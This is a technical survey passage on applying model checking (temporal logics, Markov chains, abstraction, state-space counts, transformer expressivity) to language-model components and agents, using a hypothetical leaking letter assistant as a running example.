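# Applying finite-state model checking to components built from language models

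## What model checking needs and what a language model is

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a system with finitely many states has a given property. The user describes the system and writes the property as a formula. A program called a model checker then searches every behavior the description allows and reports either that the property holds or how it fails. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson developed the method in the early 1980s, and Queille and Sifakis arrived at it independently. Its first large success was in hardware. Clarke and Lerda (2007) recall in *Model Checking* that Intel had to withdraw many Pentium processors because of a design bug, that researchers soon showed formal verification could have caught it, and that many chip makers then adopted the technique.

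Interest in applying model checking to language models comes from their use in larger programs, where they now choose actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) names software engineering, healthcare, customer service and driving as settings where these actions can have irreversible effects. A *language-model component* is a part of a software system whose output comes from a language model, together with the code that builds the model's prompt and reads its answer. No model checker can check such a component directly. Someone must first build a finite model of the component, and whatever the checker proves applies directly only to that finite model.

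### States, moves and probabilities

The simplest finite model is a *transition system*. It has a finite set of states, one or more initial states, a set of allowed moves between states, and a labelling that lists which basic facts hold in each state. Clarke and Lerda, who call it a Kripke structure, illustrate it with an alarm clock that can be off, on, ringing or snoozed. The clock can go from ringing to snoozed but not from on to snoozed, because only a ringing alarm can be snoozed. A *run* is an endless sequence of states that follows the allowed moves. Every state therefore needs at least one successor, and a finished system repeats its last state forever.

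For example, a finite model of an assistant that writes letters from confidential records could have three states: "draft", "approved" and "leaked". From "draft", it can move to "approved", return to "draft" for another attempt, or move to "leaked". Each of the other two states can only move to itself. This transition system records which moves are possible but not how likely they are.

A *Markov chain* (in full, a discrete-time Markov chain) adds that information. Each move has a fixed probability, and the probabilities of the moves leaving a state sum to one. Suppose the assistant goes from "draft" to "approved" with probability 0.7, back to "draft" with 0.2 and to "leaked" with 0.1. These probabilities may depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there, a condition called the *Markov property*. For the assistant, this means the third attempt must be exactly as likely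 to leak as the first. In a model with a single "draft" state, this assumption fails if earlier drafts stay in the prompt and influence later ones.

Many systems also contain decisions for which nobody can give a probability, such as a user's next request or an attacker's next message. A *Markov decision process* represents these decisions as a set of available actions in each state, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action based on the history so far. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, so the process behaves as a Markov chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov chain as a Markov decision process with one choice per state. In the letter example, the surrounding program might submit a draft directly, with the probabilities above, or redact it first,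 with probabilities of 0.6 for approval, 0.38 for another draft and 0.02 for a leak.

### Writing the property down

Stating properties of runs requires a language that can express order in time. *Temporal logic* does this by adding operators to propositional logic: X ("in the next state"), F ("at some point"), G ("at every point") and U ("until"). Three versions matter for language-model components, and they differ in what a formula describes.

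A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. The formula G ¬leaked means that the letter never leaks. The assistant violates it, since a run can go straight from "draft" to "leaked". Dantas and colleagues give a typical example for agents, G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), which forbids data access in any state where the agent has not authenticated itself. Because an agent's plan ends after finitely many actions, they interpret such formulas over finite sequences of states, using a variant of LTL called LTLf.

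Computation tree logic (CTL) describes how possible futures branch. It puts A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path") in front of each temporal operator. AG(draft ⇒ EF approved) means that whenever the letter is a draft, approval is still possible. The assistant satisfies this formula, even though some of its runs never reach approval. No LTL formula expresses the same property, because the property depends on what could still happen, not only on what happens along one run.

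Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, replaces "all" and "some" with a bound on probability. The formula P≤0.15 [F leaked] means that the probability that the letter ever leaks is at most 0.15. This probability is an example of a *reachability probability*, the probability of ever entering a given set of states. Most probabilistic analyses of language models report a reachability probability.

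G ¬leaked is also a *safety property*, which means that something bad must never happen and that a finite piece of a run is enough to refute the property. Translating an English requirement into the right formula is another weak point, because a checker verifies the formula it is given even if that formula is wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite one benchmark on which language models translated requirements into LTL correctly in 44.4% of cases unaided and in 86.11% when a user could resolve ambiguities.

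### How a checker finds its answer

The most direct technique is to visit the states one by one. The checker starts from the initial state, generates all successors, stores the new ones, and repeats the process from those until it finds no more. In Stormvogel, a Python library that Volk and colleagues use to build models, the modeller must supply a test for whether two states are the same, which must include every detail that matters to later behaviour. The modeller must also ensure that the state space is finite. A counter that can grow without limit would keep the search running forever, so the library stops at a size limit that the user can set.

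Once it has the states, a CTL checker evaluates the formula from its smallest parts outwards. To evaluate EF approved, it marks the states labelled "approved", then every state that has a move into a marked state, and repeats this second step until there are no more states to mark. An LTL checker translates the negation of the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the forbidden runs, combines this automaton with the system, and looks for a run that both allow. If there is none, the property holds. Otherwise, the checker prints the run as a *counterexample*, which is a concrete sequence of states that breaks the property, often a finite path followed by a loop that repeats forever. For the assistant, the counterexample to G ¬leaked is the sequence "draft", "leaked". SPIN, a long-established checker for communicating programs, searches individual states in this way.

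Symbolic checkers encode each state as a string of bits and represent a whole set of states as one Boolean function, so they don't have to list states individually. They store the function in a compact graph called a binary decision diagram, and one operation on the diagram handles millions of states together. NuSMV is the best-known tool of this kind. Clarke and Lerda warn that some Boolean functions have only exponentially large diagrams, so the gain is common but not guaranteed. They also describe bounded model checking, which uses a solver for Boolean formulas to check whether a counterexample of length *k* exists and then raises *k*. Finding none up to length 20 doesn't rule out one of length 21. To rule out all longer counterexamples, the user must know a length within which any violation would appear, and the bounds that researchers can compute for that length are often too large to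 be useful.

In its broader sense, "finite-state model checking" includes symbolic checking of finite systems, but practitioners sometimes use the term only for state-by-state search. *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026), a software engineer's essay, uses the narrower sense. It calls the technique obsolete since symbolic methods arrived in the mid-1990s and says it survives mainly because any programmer can understand it. That verdict is too harsh for probabilistic work, where *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm (Extended Abstract)* (2016) recommends explicit matrices for small and moderately sized models and reserves decision diagrams for gigantic ones.

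Probabilities call for arithmetic on top of search. Let *x* be the probability that the assistant, now in "draft", ever leaks. One step takes it to "approved", from which no leak can follow, back to "draft", where the probability is *x* again, or to "leaked", where it is 1. Hence

*x* = 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × *x* + 0.1 × 1,

and so *x* = 0.1 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.125. The result exceeds the 0.1 of a single step because every return to "draft" is another opportunity to leak. A larger chain gives one such linear equation per state, and the checker solves them together.

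The system of equations does not initially have a unique solution, because "Approved" loops to itself and its equation is *y* = *y*, which any number satisfies. To make the solution unique, the checker first searches the graph for states that cannot reach the target and sets their probability to zero.

For a Markov decision process, the checker computes the worst or best case over all policies, so each equation contains a maximum or minimum over the actions. If the program around the assistant may submit directly or redact first, the highest leak probability satisfies *x* = max(0.1 + 0.2*x*, 0.02 + 0.38*x*). The solution is again 0.125, reached by always submitting directly. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest leak probability, 0.02 / 0.62, or about 0.032, reached by always redacting first. The checker can also return the policy, which is often more useful than the number.

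Work on language models repeatedly uses two probabilistic checkers, PRISM and Storm. Most such tools accept PRISM's modelling language, which has the same name. Storm accepts that language and several others, and Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, stress that users can exchange its solvers. Volk and colleagues use a running example of a size that such a tool handles easily, a children's board game with 22,469 states about picking fruit before a raven arrives. Storm found the highest achievable probability of winning, 0.6314, in hundredths of a second. Its answers are numerical approximations with a default precision of one in a million. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision to 0.1, the same query returned 0.58.

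When a model violates a probability bound, a single run is seldom enough for a counterexample. Suppose the requirement were P≤0.11 [F leaked]. The run that leaks at once has probability 0.1, which is within the bound. The run that returns to "draft" once and then leaks has probability 0.02, so the two together have probability 0.12 and exceed the bound. An engineer looking for the cause of such a violation may have to read many runs, none of which exceeds the bound on its own.

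### Too many states, and what merging them costs

The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of parts. A program with thirty yes-or-no variables can have more than a billion states, and five components with ten states each can have 100,000 combined states. Researchers call this *state explosion*. *The changing role of finite-state model checking* gives the example of a distributed system that becomes intractable when the modeller goes from three machines to five. In *Model Checking*, the abstract of a talk on his 27 years of work on the problem, Clarke acknowledged that state explosion is inevitable in the worst case but reported progress for classes of system that are common in practice. Such progress comes from regularity in the systems. The fruit game has 44,954 transitions, but a decision diagram with 946 nodes represents all of them because the four kinds of fruit follow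 the same rules.

*Abstraction* addresses the problem by merging many concrete states into one abstract state. Usually, one abstract state can move to another whenever at least one concrete state in the first can move to at least one in the second, and an abstract state counts as bad if any concrete state in it is bad. Replacing each state in a real run with its abstract state then gives a run of the abstract model. The model is therefore an *over-approximation*, meaning that it contains every run of the real system and possibly more. Safety properties carry over because if no abstract run reaches a bad abstract state, no real run reaches a bad concrete state.

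The extra runs can cause false alarms. Suppose the assistant's drafts either contain client data or don't, and only those that do can leak. If the assistant starts without client data and cannot obtain any, the real system is safe. But merging the two kinds into one "draft" state gives the abstract model a move from "draft" to "leaked", because one of the merged states has that move. The checker then reports a leak that cannot happen, called a *spurious counterexample*. Splitting the merged state removes it. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates this cycle. It checks a coarse model, tests whether the counterexample is real, and if it is not, splits the groups that caused it and checks again. Dantas and colleagues propose such a scheme for agents that starts by merging harmless actions such as read-only queries. Over-approximation also cannot show that something good is possible,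 as in EF approved, because the run that shows it may be one of the extra ones.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) used model checking to verify the decision-making part of autonomous vehicles and similar machines without modelling the physical world. They analysed which perceptions could reach the agent program and had the checker try every combination, including any the world could not produce. The proofs therefore hold however the world behaves, but they show only that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, not that the belief is correct. These agents had explicit beliefs, goals and plans that a checker could read, whereas a language model has no explicit list of them.

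Markov chains allow a stricter kind of merging that loses nothing. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) states the condition for it, which is called probabilistic bisimulation. States in the same group must have the same labels and the same total probability of moving into each group, regardless of which states in that group they move to. Suppose short and long drafts both lead to "approved" with probability 0.7 and to "leaked" with probability 0.1. Otherwise, a short draft is always followed by a long one, while a long draft may be followed by either kind. Both kinds lead to another draft with total probability 0.2, so the merged chain is exact and the probability of eventually reaching "leaked" is still 0.125.

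Now suppose long drafts leak with probability 0.3 and gain approval with probability 0.5, and each kind of draft turns into the other with probability 0.2. An assistant that starts with a short draft then has a 1/6 chance of ever leaking, and one that starts with a long draft has a 1/3 chance. A merged "draft" state with the average leak probability of 0.2 gives 0.25, which is wrong in both cases. Merging also breaks the Markov property, because the next move from the merged state depends on which kind of draft came before. Where the condition does hold, merging can make a model much smaller. Volk and colleagues report that exact merging removed 95% of the states of the fruit game.

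### Language models and agents

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Tokens come from a fixed finite list, the *vocabulary*, which Dantas and colleagues put at around 100,000 entries. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) defines a language model as a function from a string of tokens to a probability distribution over the vocabulary. This *next-token distribution* gives each token's probability of coming next. To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the string, and calls the function again, until the model emits an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Because the vocabulary and the window are both finite, the number of possible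 inputs is also finite, although it grows exponentially with length.

The *temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The network assigns each token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at *T* = 1, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at *T* = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and generation becomes deterministic in principle. The temperature is therefore part of the system under study, and a leak probability computed at one temperature does not carry over to another.

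The network turns the input string into scores by computing *internal activations*, long lists of numbers that it derives layer by layer from the text and from its weights, which training has fixed. Software usually keeps the activations of earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them. A computer stores each number in finitely many bits, so a list of fixed length has only finitely many possible values. Descriptions of neural networks treat the numbers as real, which would make the space of activations continuous and the model an infinite-state system, whose states cannot all be enumerated.

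An *agent* is a language model in a loop with tools. Dantas and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent observes the current situation, generates the next action, executes it, observes the outcome, and repeats. An ordinary program, the *controller*, runs this loop. It assembles the prompt, calls the model, extracts an action such as a database query or an email from the reply, executes it if the rules permit, and adds the result to the text for the next round. The model contributes only a string of tokens in each round. The rest of the loop is the kind of conventional software that model checkers have handled for decades.

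Length is the main obstacle. In the literature that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas programming tasks can take more than 100 and autonomous research more than 500. They argue that open-ended agents cannot be checked exhaustively because each step has as many branches as the vocabulary has tokens. This argument applies when each move in the model is one token. If a move is a whole tool call, the number of branches is the number of different calls the modeller chooses to distinguish, which may be a dozen.

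### Three choices behind every finite model

Model checking a language-model component requires deciding what counts as a state, where the transitions come from, and who labels the states.

A state can be the entire text so far, the network's internal numbers, or a summary such as the controller's current mode plus a few flags for "authenticated" and "budget exceeded". The entire text determines the next-token distribution, so it satisfies the Markov property, but it produces an astronomical number of states. A summary may produce few enough states to fit on one page, but it will merge situations in which the language model behaves differently, as the single "draft" state did with short and long drafts. The modeller then needs either an over-approximation or evidence that the difference is small.

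Transitions can come from the language model's own output distribution, from counts over recorded runs, or from the cautious assumption that the model may give any answer. That assumption requires no knowledge of the model, but it yields no probabilities. The other two sources do, and errors in those probabilities can become larger errors in the result. Volk and colleagues tested this in the fruit game by letting the probability of each die face vary between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best achievable probability of winning, 0.6314 with a fair die, then ranged from 0.4315 to 0.7961. These small changes to the die affected the result far more than the player's strategy did. Few estimates of a language model's behaviour will be accurate to within 1/36.

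Model checking needs a procedure for labelling every state. This is easy for an alarm clock, which is either ringing or not, but deciding whether a letter contains a leak requires a judgement about meaning. Gross and colleagues leave the procedure to the user, who supplies a function from text to a whole number, such as one that counts male and female terms as a measure of bias. The checker's results are exact only with respect to that number. If a leak detector searches for account numbers written as digits and the model spells one out in words, the detector will not label the state "leaked", and the checker can report a proof that the system never leaks even though it does.

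## Treating every possible text as a state

A language model's next token depends on much of what came before it, so generated text does not look like a Markov chain. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) lists this puzzle among the elementary questions that most presentations skip. The text can still be modeled as a Markov chain if each state is the whole text inside the context window, because that text determines the probabilities of the next token.

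*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, October 2024, revised February 2025) shows that a model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens (*T* is not temperature here) and a context window of *K* tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are all the sequences of one to *K* tokens. The chain produces every continuation with exactly the probability that the model gives it.

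Since the chain is finite, every PCTL question about the model's text has an exact answer in principle.

### Append a token, then drop the oldest

A user's prompt determines the initial state. If the sequence has fewer than *K* tokens, the model's next token is added to the end, and the longer sequence is the next state. Once the sequence has *K* tokens, adding a new token also removes the oldest one. In both cases, the transition probability is the probability the model assigns to the new token.

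All other moves have probability zero, so each state has exactly *T* successors, although the chain has *T*(*T^K* − 1)/(*T* − 1) states in total. Zekri and colleagues calculate that the share of non-zero entries in the transition matrix is (*T* − 1)/(*T^K* − 1), which is why they call the matrix sparse. Their formal test for an impossible move contains a slip. It compares the two sequences shifted by one place, which is correct for a full window but, read literally, would make it impossible to add a token to a shorter sequence. Their proof counts these moves correctly, so the result still holds.

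*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the same append-and-drop chain for *n*-gram models, an older, non-neural kind of language model that predicts each token from the previous *n* − 1. A smaller state would make the chain smaller, but the chain would not describe the model accurately. In *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use only the last token as the state in their main theorems, which gives *T* states, and they acknowledge that real language models do not satisfy this assumption.

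Even the full window may not contain enough information to check some properties. Suppose an agent must authenticate before it reads a record. If the authentication has scrolled out of the window by the time the agent reads the record, the state no longer shows whether it happened. The checker then has to add a flag for whether the agent has authenticated, which can double the number of states.

### A chain small enough to write out

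Zekri and colleagues illustrate the result with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. There are 2 sequences of length one, 4 of length two and 8 of length three, so the chain has 14 states. Its matrix has 14 × 14 = 196 entries, of which 28 are non-zero, two in each row. From "01", for example, the chain can move only to "010" or "011".

They generated 40 digits using a rule that makes the next digit 0 if the previous three add up to an even number, and 1 otherwise. This gave 37 training examples for a small GPT-type network. They then fed the network every possible input and filled the matrix with its next-token probabilities. The moves between full windows are as follows.

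| Full window | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 | Digit under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 001 | 0 |
| 001 | 010 | 011 | 1 |
| 010 | 100 | 101 | 1 |
| 011 | 110 | 111 | 0 |
| 100 | 000 | 001 | 1 |
| 101 | 010 | 011 | 0 |
| 110 | 100 | 101 | 0 |
| 111 | 110 | 111 | 1 |

The windows 010 and 110 have the same two possible successors, but the rule selects a different one for each, so the oldest token still influences the choice at the step when it drops out.

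A sequence that follows the rule exactly stays in one of four separate loops. The window 000 repeats forever, and so does 111. The windows 010 and 101 alternate, and the other four cycle in the order 001, 011, 110, 100. A training sequence that obeys the rule therefore contains at most four of the eight full windows. The matrix also has rows for the remaining windows, which the network fills by generalizing from the training sequence.

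### The size of a real chain

GPT-3, a 2020 model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context window of 2,048. Zekri and colleagues count about 10^9632 non-zero transitions for it. It was trained on about 5 × 10^11 tokens. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a context window of one million has about 10^5,301,030 possible sequences.

Sparsity does not help much here, because it limits each row to 200,000 non-zero entries but does not reduce the number of rows, which is the main problem. Building only the states reachable from a particular prompt does not help either. There are 200,000 such states after one token and 40 billion after two, whereas the board game that Storm solved had 22,469 states in all. Any practical checker that starts from the prompt has to truncate the tree of continuations.

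A symbolic checker could encode a full window in about 18 million bits, but its decision diagram would also have to represent the next-token probabilities, which a large network can compute from every token in the window. Such diagrams stay small when the system is regular, and there is little reason to expect that regularity here. Exact merging faces a similar difficulty because it requires the merged texts to have exactly equal probabilities of moving into each group.

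### What has to stay fixed

The equivalence requires the same transition matrix throughout the run, so neither the weights nor the sampling rule can change. Pethkar and colleagues treat temperature and similar settings as already part of the next-token probabilities, which works as long as the sampling rule depends only on the current window. A penalty for tokens that the model has used anywhere in a long output depends on text that may have left the window, so the state would also need to record those tokens. The same input must also always produce the same distribution, which deployed systems do not guarantee.

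The window has to be a hard limit. Zekri and colleagues exclude recurrent networks, an older design that carries a running summary of everything it has read, because the summary can preserve information from any distance back. A transformer, the design behind current language models, can have the same problem if its software keeps the stored activations of recent tokens after older tokens leave the window. Those activations still reflect the older tokens, so two runs with identical windows could continue differently. The proof covers a program that recomputes everything from the truncated text.

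Tools and outside memory break the equivalence more obviously. When an agent queries a database, the answer that enters the text depends on the database's contents and wasn't generated by the model. The chain would need those contents in its state, along with probabilities for whatever else can change them. A controller that replaces old messages with a summary also breaks the append-and-drop rule, because one step can rewrite most of the window.

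### Does generation settle down?

Zekri and colleagues also prove that the chain has a unique *stationary distribution*, a set of probabilities over the states that another step leaves unchanged. As generation continues, the probability of finding the chain in any given state approaches its stationary value, whatever the prompt was. The proof starts from the fact that short sequences can only grow, so the chain leaves them behind within *K* steps. It can then get from any full window to any other in exactly *K* steps, because the model could write out the second window token by token.

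That last step needs every token to have positive probability after every text. The exponential in the formula for next-token probabilities guarantees this at any positive temperature, at least in exact arithmetic. Many sampling rules remove this guarantee. Top-*k* sampling, for instance, gives probability zero to all but the *k* most likely tokens. If a network had learned the digit rule perfectly and always chose its most likely token, the four loops would stay separate and the starting point would determine which one the chain followed. Other work takes the condition as a premise. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* claims a unique stationary distribution only if every context can eventually lead to every other and the chain has no fixed period. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) assumes both conditions. It also assumes that the first token comes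 from the stationary distribution, which is not how a user's prompt arises.

The chain must also keep generating forever, whereas real models stop. In *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models*, Bradley and Vigneaux (2025) describe a model that stops when it draws an end token or the text reaches a maximum length. They note that a chain with an *absorbing state*, one that it never leaves, cannot satisfy the condition that every state leads to every other. Adding such a "stopped" state to the chain of Zekri and colleagues reverses their result. If the end token always has positive probability, that probability has a positive minimum *p*, because there are finitely many windows. The chance that the model is still writing after *n* tokens is then at most (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Aboulalaâ calls models that stop with probability one *tight*. The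 only stationary distribution of such a model puts all the probability on "stopped" and contains no information about the text.

This difference determines which properties are worth checking. In the version that never stops, every text that fits in the window eventually appears with probability 1, including any confidential account number. Suppose a network for the digit example gives the correct digit with probability 0.9 in every full window. Starting from 000, it reaches 111 within three tokens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, yet the probability that it ever reaches 111 is 1. A stop token or a length limit makes the reachability probability informative again. But as long as every token remains possible, every text that fits within the limit has a nonzero probability. The formula G ¬leaked therefore fails for every model whose output can be long enough to contain a leak, and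 only a bound on the probability can distinguish a model that rarely leaks from one that often does.

The speed of convergence is a further problem. Zekri and colleagues bound the distance from the stationary distribution after *n* tokens by (1 − 2ε)^(⌊*n*/*K*⌋ − 1), where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in *K* steps. They plot this bound for three large models using an ε of one in a million. That value is impossibly large for these models, because there are *T^K* possible windows after *K* steps and their probabilities sum to one, so the smallest is at most 1/*T^K*. For GPT-3 this is below 10^−9628, and the bound falls under one half only after more than 10^9630 tokens. Real convergence might be much faster, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

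In Zekri and colleagues' experiment, the small network's chain converged to its stationary distribution in 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 steps at temperature 1, but at 0.2 it had not converged after a million. At a low temperature the network almost always picks the most probable digit, and with only eight full windows it must soon return to one it has already visited. Repetition of this kind keeps the chain away from its stationary distribution, whereas Zekri and colleagues connect that distribution with *looping*, the tendency of some models to repeat themselves endlessly.

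### Counting only plausible text

Nearly all the sequences in these counts are gibberish. Pethkar and colleagues contrast a sentence about a cat on a mat with a scrambled version, and propose counting only the meaningful contexts. They estimate that there are about *Tb*^(*K* − 1) of these, where *b*, the *effective branching factor*, is roughly the number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given text. The first token can be any of *T*, and each later one comes from about *b* candidates. They call this a reasonable estimate but do not measure *b* or give a proof.

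The reduction is enormous, but the chain is still too large to enumerate. Even with *b* = 2, which is far too low for ordinary prose, a chain built on GPT-3's context window would have about 10^621 plausible states.

The estimate is more useful for learning probabilities from data. Zekri and colleagues say that the number of samples needed to fill in the matrix by counting how often each move occurs grows like *T^K*. If only *b* moves out of each state matter, far fewer rows need learning, and each row has far fewer probabilities to learn. Pethkar and colleagues use this argument to explain why a model might pick up a new word from relatively few examples. But they assume that each next-token probability is either zero or above some fixed minimum. This conflicts with the stationary-distribution result, which requires every token to have a positive probability, however small.

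Zekri and colleagues give a guarantee about how much training data a model needs to match the true probabilities of language. The guarantee bounds the error averaged over text drawn from the language, so a model can satisfy it and still be badly wrong on rare sequences.

Rare sequences are also easier to reach than they may seem. Aboulalaâ points out that ungrammatical text has a small but nonzero probability. If the tokens outside the plausible few have a combined probability of 0.1% at each step, a 1,000-token answer has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Anyone using a checker that explored only plausible states would need to know how much probability it had left out, and the branching estimate doesn't provide that figure.

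Whoever writes the prompt chooses the initial state, so an attacker doesn't have to rely on chance to reach an unusual one. The prompt can be a string of random characters or a mixture of languages that appears in no corpus. The network returns a next-token distribution for every sequence it can read, so the chain has transitions out of that state too, and some of them may lead to a leak. A proof that covers only plausible text doesn't rule out such a leak unless the surrounding program rejects the prompt before the model reads it.

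## Numerical precision and the size of the network's own state

The chain over token sequences treats the network as a black box that turns a text into probabilities. A modeller could instead use the network's activations as the state. Activations are continuous in theory, but computers store them with finite precision, which determines how many values they can take.

A vector in a language model might realistically contain 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, it occupies 65,536 bits and has at most 2^65,536 possible values, or about 10^19,728. The true exponent is slightly lower because some bit patterns represent infinity or aren't numbers. Compressing each number to 4 bits reduces the count to 2^16,384, or about 10^4,932. Both counts are finite but far too large to enumerate. How much their size matters depends on what the network does with the vector.

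### Where different designs keep their memory

A transformer computes new vectors for every token, and its software keeps many of them for later use. If a network has 32 layers and stores two vectors of this width per layer, each token adds about 4.2 million bits, while the token itself takes only 18 bits with a vocabulary of 200,000. The extra bits add no new states, because the network computes them from the text without any random choice, so there can never be more sets of activations than texts. GPT-3's window can hold about 10^9,628 different full-length texts, which is fewer than the possible values of a single vector, so nearly all of those values never occur. The text therefore describes a transformer's state in fewer bits than the activations do.

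A *recurrent* network, by contrast, carries one vector of fixed size and updates it after each token, *hₙ* = *g*(*hₙ₋₁*, *aₙ*), where *aₙ* is the new token and *g* is the function learned in training. It keeps nothing else of the text. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) state in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that a recurrent network with *D* numbers of *k* bits each behaves like a *finite automaton* with 2^(*kD*) states. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between finitely many states. With *k* = 16 and *D* = 4,096, the number of states is again 2^65,536, and here it does describe the system's memory.

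*State-space models* are newer networks of the same kind. Each layer multiplies its previous vector by a matrix, adds a term that depends on the current input, and passes the result on. Alsmann and Lange (2025) count at most 2^(*Ldb*) combined states for *L* layers that each store *d* numbers of *b* bits (*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*). For 32 layers of the width above, this is about 10^631,305.

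Zekri and colleagues excluded recurrent networks from their chain over texts, but a chain can use the network's vector as its state. The vector determines the probabilities of the next token, and the vector and token together determine the next vector, so the Markov property holds without a limit on text length. Texts that lead to the same vector also merge into one state without loss. However, early merging is not guaranteed. With a vocabulary of 200,000, the number of possible texts exceeds the number of values the single vector can take only once the texts reach 3,722 tokens, or about 119,000 tokens for the 32-layer model. Until then, a checker that starts from the prompt may have to follow 200,000 branches from each state at every step, as it would with texts.

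All these counts are valid only if the same state and token always lead to the same next state. Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that this requires a fixed order of evaluation, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In a common 16-bit format, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, since 2049 has no exact representation and rounds down each time, whereas 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. If the software changes the order of addition between runs, the model has no single set of transitions.

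### Models that feed vectors back to themselves

Some models reason partly in vectors instead of words, a technique called latent reasoning. After reading the prompt, such a model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, whereas an ordinary model would first pick a token. It repeats this for several steps and then returns to writing words.

The visible text still determines the state if the vectors are computed from it by fixed arithmetic and it also determines the number of vector steps. For example, if a model always makes six vector steps after a question, anyone with the text and the weights can recompute all six vectors, so the chain over texts still gives the right probabilities for the next word. As with stored activations, this fails if the vectors stay in memory after the text they came from has left the window.

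In an ordinary model, every random draw adds a token to the text. If a model also adds random noise to a vector before feeding it back, the text no longer determines the vectors. Two runs can produce the same text with different vectors and go on to give different probabilities for the next word. The state must therefore include the vectors, and a single step can have up to 2^65,536 outcomes instead of 200,000.

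Vector steps make labeling harder even when nothing is random. A procedure that reads only text can check the model's final text but not these steps. Checking a property such as "the model never plans to use the customer's password" would require labeling the vectors themselves.

### What a fixed-precision transformer can recognise

Counting a network's possible states reveals little about how the network uses them. Researchers have also studied which strings a network can tell apart. The network reads a whole string and accepts or rejects it, and the set of strings it accepts is the *language* it recognises. A language model fits this format once someone chooses a yes-or-no question about its output, such as whether the model gives a forbidden next token a probability above one half.

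Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, prove that a certain idealised transformer recognises exactly the languages that a small fragment of LTL can define. Here the logic describes what the network computes, whereas in model checking it specifies what the system should do. A formula in the fragment can refer to the symbol at the current position, combine statements with "and" and "not", and use a single temporal operator, "at some earlier position". It is evaluated from just past the end of the string. It can express, for example, that an "a" occurs somewhere before a "b", which occurs somewhere before a "c". The fragment has no operator for "immediately before" or "ever since".

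*Partially ordered* automata, which may stay in a state but never return to one they have left, recognize exactly the same languages. One such automaton records whether a user has ever logged in by staying in one state until the first login, then moving permanently to a second. A partially ordered automaton cannot track whether the user is logged in now, since every logout would take it back to an earlier state. The logic cannot track this either. A formula can express that a login followed a logout, and it can nest such statements to a fixed depth, but it cannot identify the most recent event in a long enough log of logins and logouts.

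The theorem makes five assumptions about the network:

- It stores each number with a fixed precision that does not grow with the text.
- It uses soft attention. Each position gives every position it can see a weight, computed with the same exponential formula that turns scores into token probabilities, and takes the weighted average of their vectors.
- Attention at each position covers only earlier positions and excludes the position itself, which Li and Cotterell call strict future masking.
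- The network has no positional encoding, meaning no numbers that tell it where each token stands.
- It acts as a recogniser and gives its verdict at an end marker.

Li and Cotterell's main theorem assumes soft attention, fixed precision and no positional encodings. The first two assumptions match real systems well, but most real systems use positional encodings, which give a network another way to find the latest login. Li and Cotterell discuss positional encodings separately from the theorem.

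Fixed precision limits attention because small weights round to zero. Suppose the smallest positive number a machine can store is 0.001. If a position spreads its attention equally over 5,000 earlier tokens, each token's weight is 0.0002, which rounds to zero, so the position receives no information from them. It is therefore not obvious that such a network can detect whether a symbol occurred earlier if it occurred too many times. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. The table shows their example, where precision is so low that attention can cover only one matching position. The symbol to detect, "a", is at positions 1, 3 and 5.

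| What the network computes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" is here | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer: "a" occurred earlier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "a" is here and the first layer found an earlier one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer: such a position occurred earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either layer found something | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer fails at positions 4 and 5, where its attention is divided between two earlier occurrences. The second layer can reliably find the positions in the third row because there are always few of them, since the first layer soon stops detecting earlier occurrences. The last row is correct everywhere. Li and Cotterell also use the same rounding to show the converse, that the network can do nothing beyond the fragment. Only a limited number of weights can differ from zero, so each weighted average is a sum of limited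 length, which the logic can reproduce.

### What trained networks learned

Li and Cotterell also trained small transformers of this type on twelve artificial languages. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings 41 to 500, so a network had to learn a rule that works at any length. They ran each experiment 15 times, once for each combination of five random seeds and three learning rates, and counted a language as learned if at least one run classified every test string correctly.

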